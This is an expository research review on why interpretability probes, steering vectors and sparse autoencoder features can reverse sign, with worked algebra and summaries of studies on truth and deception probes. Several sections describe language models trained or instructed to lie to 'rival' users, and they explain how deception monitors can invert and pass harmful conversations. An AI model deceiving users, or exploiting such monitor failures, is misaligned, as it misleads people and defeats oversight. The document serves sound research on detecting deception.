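# When the sign of an interpretability feature misleads: probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features that track something real but reverse

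## What the sign of a feature is, and the ways it can mislead

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how such models work internally, study activations because they can carry information that the written output leaves out, such as whether a statement is true. Much of their work consists of finding directions, which are vectors in the space of activations that line up with some property of the text. Every direction has two ends, and researchers must decide which one stands for the property. If they choose the wrong end, the direction still tracks something real, but anyone who relies on it will draw the opposite of the right conclusion.

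Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's initial vector. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. Attention heads, which are components of a layer, move information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to that of the current one. The residual stream has no built-in axes, because the whole space could be rotated, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. A rotation can turn any vector into its negative, so nothing in the space itself determines which end of a direction is positive.

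### Reading a direction and adding it

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to read a property from activations. The plainest recipe needs two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. Average the activations of each set and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the means for the positive and negative examples. The score of a new activation $h$ is the inner product $v \cdot h$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Positive examples are guaranteed to score higher on average only on the texts used to compute the means, where the gap between the two mean scores is $v \cdot \mu_{+} - v \cdot \mu_{-} = v \cdot v$, which cannot be negative.

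Many probes also correct for how widely activations spread within each set. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a standard correction, the Fisher discriminant $w = \Sigma^{-1} v$, where $\Sigma$ records how the entries vary together inside the two sets. This correction can flip the sign of a single weight. Suppose activations have two entries, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 inside each set, and the mean difference $v$ is (1, 0.5). The formula then gives weights in the ratio 2 to −1. The second entry is higher when the property is present, but its weight is negative because the probe uses it to cancel out spread in the first. The sign is therefore a property of the whole score and can't be read from a single weight.

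Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model runs, software replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is now a steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative strength subtracts the vector. There is a trap here, which follows from a point that Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, make about the geometry. At the place of steering, a positive strength always raises the direction's own score, since $v \cdot (h + \alpha v) = v \cdot h + \alpha\, v \cdot v$. A probe that uses the same vector there will register more of the property even if the model's text shows less of it. To learn what the addition did, one has to look further along, and in the end at the text.

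A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. People name the features afterwards, usually from the texts on which each one is most active.

### AUROC and its mirror image

The usual metric for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If two positive examples score 2 and 5 and two negative ones score 1 and 3, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

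Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the order of every pair, so the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25. In general, reversing a score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$. A probe with an AUROC of 0.05 therefore carries as much ranking information as one with 0.95, while a probe at 0.5 carries none. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses this identity to argue that truth probes that invert when a model deceives still track something related to the truth.

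Reversing the sign of a probe that scores 0.05 would make it useful, but only someone who knows the score would know to do this. Measuring the score requires labelled examples from the situation in which the probe will run, and a safety monitor often has to work where such labels are scarce.

### Three questions behind one plus sign

Calling a feature "positive for" a property can refer to any of three signs. The reading sign is whether a high score goes with more or less of the named property, and AUROC measures it. The effect sign is whether adding the direction increases or decreases the behaviour. The third sign is whether the feature's name leads people to expect good or bad behaviour.

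In an invented example, a pharmacy runs a chatbot, and its engineers find a direction whose highest-scoring replies all mention overdoses. They name it "overdose" and, because that sounds bad, set an alarm on high scores. The direction's reading sign for overdose talk is positive, but nearly all the replies that mention overdoses are careful ones that warn the customer, so the alarm goes off on good behaviour. One engineer notices this and adds the direction to get more warnings. The chatbot stops giving them, which means the direction's effect sign is negative.

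Real directions can also show a milder mismatch, in which the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best one for steering it but the signs agree. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, holding fixed how much the steering disturbed unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was no closer to the probe end of the range they tested than the best reading direction was, and it was generally nearer to the plain difference of means.

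In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction whose effect in steering was the reverse of what its sign in detection suggested. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, about real things and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). The difference of means separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more, rather than take more care with invented names as one might hope. This pattern is close to what Torop and colleagues call an inverted-steering vector.

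Galeone and colleagues also built a second detector by taking the model's output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracting those for confident ones such as "The". It also separated fake from real almost perfectly. Adding this second direction cut fabrication on 100 questions about invented things from about 70% to about 40%. That reduction is not very surprising, since the direction pushes the model straight towards cautious first words. But the two directions had the same reading sign and nearly the same AUROC, so nobody could have predicted from AUROC that their effect signs would be opposite.

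### Where a sign comes from

The labels determine the sign of a supervised probe, as the algebra above shows, so swapping them reverses the probe's direction. The labels may still not mean what the researcher thinks they mean.

Principal component analysis uses no labels. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, and because the variance is the same along $v$ and $-v$, software returns one of the two arbitrarily. Researchers then have to choose the sign, and Torop and colleagues note that some do so by aligning the direction with known positive examples. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an influential study that uses principal components to identify concepts, warns that with few texts, the top component sometimes captures a superficial feature of the sample. When that happens, neither sign is correct for the intended concept.

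Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a more elaborate method with the same gap. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it as a way to find a model's representation of truth without telling the method which statements are true. They write each yes–no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract each group's mean activation so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, and training minimises

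$$\left[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

averaged over the questions. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second penalises a probe that settles on 0.5 for everything. Neither term contains the right answer. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", its mirror image gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is 0.01 both times. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) puts the point in general terms: the predictor learns the contrast between activations and not the absolute classes.

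Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the loss leaves the sign unspecified, and they sketch a way to recover it without labels from statements joined by "and". In their evaluations, they instead scored each test set under both labellings and kept the higher accuracy. This is reasonable for testing whether a truth-like direction exists, but no reported accuracy can fall below 50%, and a probe whose sign reversed between two datasets would lose no accuracy on either. Their tests of transfer between datasets therefore support a shared direction but do not show whether its sign carries over.

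Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, handled this "sign ambiguity" more strictly. They negated a probe if its AUROC fell below 0.5 on labelled validation examples. In their transfer tests, they chose the sign on the original kind of example before moving the probe to a new kind, so a reversal on the new examples would show up as an AUROC below 0.5. Choosing the sign this way still fits the probe slightly to the labels. Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC through this step alone, so they compared their probes with ten million random ones that had gone through the same step.

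SAE features raise a different difficulty, because most of them cannot take negative values. An SAE encodes an activation $h$ as $z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})$ and reconstructs it as $\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the common choices of $f$ all force every entry of $z$ to be zero or more. A pair of opposites such as male and female therefore tends to split into two separate features, or one side is lost. If a feature is active at 4, subtracting 4 units of its direction removes it. Subtracting 10 moves the activation into a range that the feature never represented in training, so its name is no guide to the effect.

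In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, to write a short description of an SAE feature when they added the feature's direction to the activations of a fixed prompt. They then reversed the features' directions by changing only the strength, from 0.2 to −0.2. A feature that the model had described as "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", "recent events" became "dates and years", and "more information" became "how to do something". The new descriptions are related in meaning to the old ones, not opposite to them. Features with similar descriptions changed in the same way even when their directions were almost at right angles, which suggests that the reversed directions carried some content rather than just noise.

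But this evidence is thin. Meng and colleagues show six selected features, the training used only positive strengths, and even at positive strength the descriptions matched the reference ones for between 52% and 81% of features, depending on the test set. The test also measures what a specially trained model writes about a direction, not how the ordinary model behaves under steering. The evidence is enough to rule out the assumption that minus "honesty" must be "dishonesty", but it doesn't show what minus "honesty" is.

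Some SAEs have signed features. Zhu and colleagues propose one that keeps the activations with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, and show a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report better reconstruction than standard SAEs in four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found reconstruction errors 30–40% lower than the standard method's on synthetic data but higher on activations from real language and vision models, so it is unclear whether signed features will replace one-sided ones.

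### Reversals and their look-alikes

A reversal is a consistent change of reading sign or effect sign, and several other things can resemble one. The most common is noise. For a score unrelated to the labels, the standard deviation of the AUROC with $m$ positive and $n$ negative examples is $\sqrt{(m+n+1)/(12mn)}$. With 20 of each, that is about 0.09, so an AUROC of 0.40 is barely more than one standard deviation below chance and is very weak evidence of a reversal. With 500 of each, it is about 0.018, and the same 0.40 would be hard to explain as noise. Small samples also inflate the AUROC of a probe whose sign was chosen after seeing the results. With 20 of each, a score unrelated to the labels will average about 0.57 if the researcher flips its sign whenever the AUROC is below 0.5.

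An unsupervised fit can also fail. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reran CCS from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets and found that it did not reliably reach a good solution on all of them. A poor CCS result may therefore come from a direction that has little to do with truth, and reversing that direction would not help. An AUROC near 0.5 usually means that the feature tracks nothing, but it can also result from pooling all the examples when the feature reads correctly in half the contexts and in reverse in the other half.

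Damage from steering can look like a reversed effect. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, and a model that produces gibberish also stops refusing, which a crude count of refusals would record as a reversal. Torop and colleagues therefore judge the sign of the effect only at strengths where the text stays coherent. Sadeghi and Becker instead hold constant the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences, but concede that equal disturbance on those sentences may not mean equal disturbance on the task. Galeone and colleagues also steer with 100 random vectors of the same size as a control. If these shift the behaviour as much as the chosen direction does, the shift is not evidence of the direction's sign.

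A monitor with a reversed signal sends human reviewers the harmless conversations and lets the harmful ones pass. This is worse than having no signal, which would give reviewers a random sample. Similarly, an intervention with a reversed effect produces more of the behaviour it was meant to prevent, while one with no effect leaves the model unchanged.

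## Fitting a probe so that its score has one meaning

Researchers can first guard against a reversed reading when they choose the fitting examples. A probe is fitted only to labelled activations, and two different properties can have identical labels on every example. If the honest replies in the fitting data are always the ones the prompt asked for, a probe fitted to detect honesty may instead detect whether the reply is as requested. This causes errors only when the honest reply is not the one requested. Researchers can prevent them by including such conversations in the fitting data and labelling them by the property the probe is meant to detect.

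### A game with an ally and a rival

Jayabahu built a small game to study this problem. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and gives a rival the opposite value. It replies with a single letter, using a code in the user's message (say, L for 0 and K for 1). The code uses newly drawn letters in every trial.

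Each trial has several labels. The truth label is the secret bit. The prescribed answer is the value the game calls for, which is the truth for an ally and the opposite for a rival. A third label records whether the letter for that answer comes first or second in the alphabet. Because the letters change at random, this label is almost uncorrelated with the prescribed answer, so a probe can't predict one well by detecting the other. Jayabahu also records the model's actual answer, which differs from the prescribed one only when the model makes a mistake.

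A researcher might fit a truth probe only on ally trials because the model is expected to be honest there. On every ally trial, the label for truth matches the label for the prescribed answer, so fitting on either set of labels gives the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Collecting more ally trials would not help, and neither would a held-out test on allies, which the probe would pass whether it tracked truth or the prescribed answer.

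On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so every positive example for one is a negative example for the other. Exchanging the classes reverses the order of every pair, just as changing the sign of the scores does, and the two AUROCs therefore sum to exactly one:

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

A truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This identity follows from the labels alone, so it is not evidence about any particular model. Jayabahu checked it on 751 combinations of run and layer only to confirm that the code was correct.

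### Fitting on both roles

To make the labels disagree, Jayabahu fitted a second probe on ally and rival trials together, using the true bit as the label for both. The main test case was Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. After training, it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. The table gives truth AUROCs at the final layer on about 150 held-out rival trials per run.

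| Model and source of the behaviour | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Probe fitted on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (mean of 3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
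| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two rows did not invert. Their deception rates were near 50% because each model gave rivals one fixed value, not because it had half learned the game. Jayabahu found this by splitting the rates by the true bit. The Llama model was truthful on every trial where the bit matched its fixed value and on none of the others, and Mistral did the same with the other value. The prescribed answer on these trials was still the opposite of the truth, but the models' answers did not depend on the true bit.

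One possible explanation is that an ally-fitted probe reads a mixture of the true bit and the answer the model is about to give. When the model always gives the same answer, that answer does not affect how the probe ranks trials, so the ranking reflects the true bit. Scoring the same probe against both the prescribed and the actual answers on trials where the model errs would test this, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

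So aliasing doesn't guarantee a reversal. Mallen and colleagues had already found a milder pattern in models fine-tuned to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their probes usually reported the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially at middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Fitting a probe only on honest contexts doesn't determine its reading sign in dishonest ones, so the sign can only be found by testing the probe there.

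### Why reversing the sign is a different remedy

Refitting the probe is better than reversing the sign of its scores. Reversal would turn the AUROC of 0.006 for rivals into 0.994, but it would make the probe wrong about allies. Using the reversed probe would require knowing in advance which conversations call for deception, which is close to what the monitor is supposed to detect.

A probe fitted on both roles has a harder task. Truth is the exclusive-or of role and prescribed answer. That is, if we code a rival as 1 and an ally as 0, the true bit is 1 when exactly one of the two labels is 1. Now imagine a probe that could use only these two properties:

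$$\text{score} = a \cdot \text{answer} + b \cdot \text{role} + c$$

The score has to rise with the prescribed answer for allies and fall as it rises for rivals, so $a$ would have to be positive for allies and negative for rivals. The role term shifts all the rival scores by the same amount, so it can't change their order. No choice of weights works for both roles, and the probe has to use something else in the activation that carries the bit.

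The cosine between the two probes also suggests that the second is not just the first with its sign corrected. In that case the cosine would be −1, but Jayabahu measured about +0.55 at layer 32 of Gemma. A positive value makes sense because both probes have to rank allies correctly. Jayabahu did not keep the held-out scores on ally trials, so the 1.000 describes rivals only. A single probe probably ranks both roles correctly on new trials, but this has not been shown.

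The second probe also had about twice as much data (700 examples against roughly 350), and Jayabahu ran no comparison at equal size. Another 350 ally trials would have been very unlikely to raise the score from 0.006 to 1.000, since they would have repeated the same ambiguity. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from separating the labels and how much from the extra examples.

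### What a score below chance does not show

The probe fitted on both roles shows that the model still represented the truth after training. The score of 0.006 is not evidence that training taught the model to hide the truth or to stop representing it. A probe with nothing to rank by would have scored near 0.5, and a probe that tracks the prescribed answer would score near zero whether or not the model still represented the truth.

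Two of the inverted scores in the table come from models that were only instructed to deceive, so inversion does not require training that rewards deception. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu at first found that an ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B and at least 0.985 on an instructed one, which looked like evidence that training hides the truth. But the instructed model also lied less reliably, to only 73.5% of rivals. In eight pairs from other model families, where both models always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals, the probes scored 0.000 on every model.

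Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the low scores in other published studies. Further training can also change the activations and make a probe fail, and a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether aliasing or changed activations caused it. Even if a probe can recover a bit, the model may not use it.

### Facts that the prompt does not state

The game's most serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit. The second probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input, whereas a safety monitor usually needs to detect a truth that the model inferred.

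Jayabahu tried to address this with a version in which the model must infer the bit. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. A probe fitted on both roles scored at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma-2-9B and 1.000 by layer 24, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But in one of these runs the model deceived only 54.5% of the time and gave allies the correct answer on only 73.3% of trials. Three attempts to reward-train a model to play this version failed, so nobody has yet shown the full pattern (a reliably deceptive trained model, an ally-fitted probe that inverts, and a recovered truth) for an inferred fact.

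This version did produce a second example of aliasing, unrelated to honesty. Jayabahu fitted a probe using only prompts in which the bit was 1 if the first quantity was larger, so "the bit is 1" and "the first quantity is larger" had identical labels. On prompts with the opposite rule, the probe's AUROC was exactly 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. A probe refitted on those prompts had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 16 onwards, so the information was available.

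### Correctness and the model's own opinion

With ordinary questions too, most answers that a model gets right are also answers it believes to be right, so a probe for correctness could be detecting that belief instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, picked one correct and one incorrect, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each one. After dropping answers on which the model was unsure, Lu had four groups: correct answers the model endorsed (A), correct answers it rejected (B), wrong answers it endorsed (C) and wrong answers it rejected (D).

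Only B and C distinguish a correctness probe, which should rank B above C, from a self-approval probe, which should rank C above B. Lu took the plain difference of means between correct and incorrect answers on mathematics problems and tested it on questions about film actors, then swapped the two datasets and repeated the test. The fit used no labels for the model's opinion, yet in all eight tests the probe tended to rank C above B, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874 for that wrong order. A developer who used such a probe to catch confident mistakes would find it reversed on those cases.

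Lu then fitted a direction that gives all four groups equal weight,

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean activation of a group. Correctness and self-approval are now uncorrelated in the weighting, as in the game when Jayabahu fitted on both roles. Yet the result was poor. Tested on the other subject, this direction ranked B against C with AUROCs between 0.167 and 0.441, below chance every time.

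Why did balancing the labels fail here? Missing knowledge may be part of it, because a model that confidently endorses a wrong answer may have nothing better stored anywhere. But that alone would give scores near 0.5. Lu's own simple model of the activations allows for another explanation. Suppose that correctness moves an activation by $\pm c$ and self-approval moves it by $\pm j$, where $c$ and $j$ are vectors. Then $w = 2c$, and the gap between the mean scores of B and C is

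$$w \cdot (\mu_B - \mu_C) = 4\,(c \cdot c - c \cdot j)$$

If the two vectors overlap and self-approval has the larger effect, $c \cdot j$ can exceed $c \cdot c$, which makes the gap negative. The fitting data are balanced, but on B and C self-approval always points the other way and determines the sign of the gap. A difference of means can't correct for this overlap. A logistic regression, the kind of probe Jayabahu used, can in principle learn to ignore $j$, but Lu did not test whether it does. Lu also selected questions that the model answered inconsistently, so the study doesn't show how common B and C are in normal use.

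### Honesty when the user expects a lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built an expectation-inverted dataset, where literal truth conflicts with what the user expects. They placed true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Since the user now expects falsehoods, they labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. In their ordinary datasets, which cover facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, the honest statements are the literally true ones.

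A probe fitted on the inverted dataset in Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth. By the complement identity, it detects literal falsehood at about 0.72, so it had learned something about literal truth with the sign reversed. Probes fitted on ordinary truth failed differently, scoring only about 0.55 on the inverted dataset. A pure literal-truth probe would have scored near 0 there and a pure expectation probe near 1, so these probes seem to have tracked neither cleanly.

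When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all their datasets together, it did well on each, about as well as the best probe for that dataset. They use this result to criticise the common argument that poor transfer between two kinds of truth shows the model has no general representation of truth. The transfer may have failed only because the fitting data did not single out the general direction.

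The joint probe measures something different from Jayabahu's, though. Ying and colleagues labelled the conflicting examples by whether a statement met the user's expectation, while Jayabahu labelled them by literal truth. Mixing the data makes the probe track one meaning rather than the other, and the labels determine which. A developer who wants to detect false statements would therefore have to label these examples the opposite way from one who wants to detect unmet expectations.

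### Predicting a reversal from two probes

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between them, but this can be misleading when activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues used a version weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

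The cosine between two probes, weighted by the covariance of the test activations, equals the correlation between their scores on the test data. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8, which looks like a reversal. But if the two entries of the activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01, the second entry hardly affects either score. The weighted cosine is then about 0.998, and the two probes would rank examples almost identically.

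In the 70-billion-parameter model, Ying and colleagues compared each probe with one fitted on the test dataset. The weighted cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), while the plain cosine explained 56%.

The reason came in a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's mean scores for the two classes, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally large and the scores within each follow a bell curve, then

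$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula also assumes that the reference probe is close to optimal and separates the classes widely. Both quantities increase with $s$, and when $s$ is zero the AUROC is 0.5 and the cosine is 0. A negative weighted cosine therefore goes with an AUROC below chance. An AUROC of 0.28, for instance, corresponds to a cosine of about −0.38.

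The relationship held across three models and 24 datasets, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every condition. It was weaker when the reference probe was a difference of means (0.79) and in simulations with very unequal classes (0.84). Using it also requires labelled examples from the new situation, which are enough to measure the AUROC directly. So it can explain a reversal but can't predict one without labels. Still, it gives a good reason not to infer agreement or reversal from a plain cosine.

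### How much the fitting prompts decide

Researchers often build a deception probe by putting the same factual statement after an honest prompt and after a dishonest one, then fitting the probe to tell which prompt came before it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%. The prompts clearly mattered most, though the exact percentages depend on the range of options tested, which included only three layers in Gemma.

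The default pair asked the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. A pair that described dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, which is still weak. Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the test scores of 16 pairs, which would normally inflate the result. But when they chose a pair using a random half of the data, the same pair came out best in nine of ten attempts, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

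In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and play down problems. A customer asked whether the company had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe scores true answers as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie. That would be the same confusion between honesty and expectation that Ying and colleagues created on purpose, but one example isn't enough to show this.

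Researchers can measure this kind of ambiguity before fitting anything. When half of the trials have the honest instruction and half the deceptive one, and the latter asks for a lie, Jayabahu shows that the labels "received the deceptive instruction" and "lied" agree at the rate

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

where each $d$ is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. A model that always obeys gives $\gamma = 1$, and then no probe fitted on these trials can separate lying from being told to lie. In the game, Gemma-2-9B reached 1.000 with the standard wording and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.785. To collect 25 trials on which the labels disagree, a researcher needs about 100 trials when $\gamma$ is 0.75 and 2,500 when it is 0.99.

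Jayabahu also tested whether probes fitted to the instruction detected when a model actually lied. The test used five wordings and held out one at a time. Only two of the held-out wordings produced enough disobedience for a fair test. At the final layer, the AUROC for actual lying was 0.607 on one and 0.080 on the other. Both the fitting and test wordings changed between these runs, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but a developer who had tried only one wording would have learned very little about the probe's sign on another.

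### Where the deciding examples come from

All of these remedies need reliably labelled examples of deception. These are easy to get in Jayabahu's game, because the software sets the bit. Safety researchers worry about deception in which a model tries to mislead people to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that good enough labelled examples of this kind do not yet exist.

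They describe several ways a label can be wrong. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be playing the role. Some prompts seem to change what the model treats as true, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. If a researcher labels these cases as deception, a probe fitted on mixed data will learn to detect reflexes or role-play, and it may still get an excellent AUROC on test examples with the same faulty labels.

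Smith and colleagues discuss training a probe on simple cases and hoping that it generalises to complex ones, but checking this would require the complex examples that are missing. Until those exist, a developer can at least list the things the probe's score could mean and count the fitting examples whose label would depend on which meaning is correct. If there are none, the fitting data give no reason to expect one sign rather than the other in a deceptive conversation.

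## Testing whether a probe's reading reverses between layers, contexts and conversation turns

Reliable examples of strategic deception are scarce, but researchers can easily write labelled examples for many other changes of context. They can negate a sentence, add a background document or continue a conversation, and then check whether a fitted probe still ranks true statements above false ones.

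### Negated statements

"The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are both true, so a truth probe should give both a high score. Early truth probes often failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, at the full stop of simple statements about cities. In early layers, the direction from false to true for ordinary statements was opposite to the one for negated statements, so a probe trained only on ordinary statements there would score negated ones in reverse. The two directions were at right angles further up and lined up in later layers.

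Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. This would correlate with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones, since Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". The log probabilities that a larger model, LLaMA-2-70B, assigned to the statements reversed in the same way. They correlated with truth at 0.85 for ordinary city statements and at −0.63 for negated ones, because France is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". The reversal can also occur without the word "not". In the 13-billion-parameter model, though not in the 70-billion one, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y".

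In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failures with two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and a polarity direction separates them with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements. The paper reports this two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and 94% accuracy on simple statements for a lie detector based on it.

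The algebra is short. Let $g$ be the general part and $q$ the polarity part. Suppose that a true ordinary statement moves the activation by $g + q$, a true negated one moves it by $g - q$, and false statements move it by the same amounts in the other direction. A difference of means fitted on ordinary statements then points along $g + q$. If $g$ and $q$ are at right angles, true statements score

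$$(g+q)\cdot(g+q) = |g|^2 + |q|^2 \quad \text{(ordinary)}$$

$$(g+q)\cdot(g-q) = |g|^2 - |q|^2 \quad \text{(negated)}$$

If $g$ has squared length 1 and $q$ has squared length 2, true statements score +3 in ordinary form and −1 when negated, while false ones score −3 and +1. The probe therefore classifies every ordinary statement correctly but misclassifies every negated one. The first line assumes that $g$ and $q$ are perpendicular, but the second holds at any angle because its cross terms cancel. The reading therefore reverses on negated statements whenever the polarity part $q$ is longer than the general part $g$.

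Fitting on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $q$ and leaves $g$, which scores +1 on true statements of either form. This is the same remedy as fitting on allies and rivals together, but applied to negation instead of the listener's role. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the fitting data improved transfer, mostly to negated statements on another subject.

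### How the reversal depends on the layer

Both studies give only a partial picture, because later work followed the two directions through the whole model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe on ordinary city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they became accurate only in the middle layers.

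They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7 the polarity direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. If we use these shares as estimates of the squared lengths, a true negated statement would score about 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28 at layer 7, zero at layer 12 and above zero by layer 16. This fits the measured reversal well, but the check is rough because the probes were logistic regressions and the two directions leave some of the variance unexplained.

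Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is an intermediate stage on the way to a more general representation, not a universal property of truth directions. The near-perfect score from layer 4 is more worrying for anyone choosing a layer, because ordinary validation would have given no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 7, where the same kind of probe is reversed on half of the sentences one might want to check.

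### Instructions and background documents

A change of context can also turn a truth direction partway without reversing it. To see what a partial turn does to a probe, let $v$ be the vector from false to true in the original context and $v'$ the same vector in the new one. If we keep using $v$ as the probe, the gap between the mean scores of true and false statements in the new context is

$$v \cdot v' = |v|\,|v'|\cos\theta$$

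where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A turn of 60 degrees halves the gap and a turn of 90 degrees removes it. Only beyond 90 degrees does the reading reverse.

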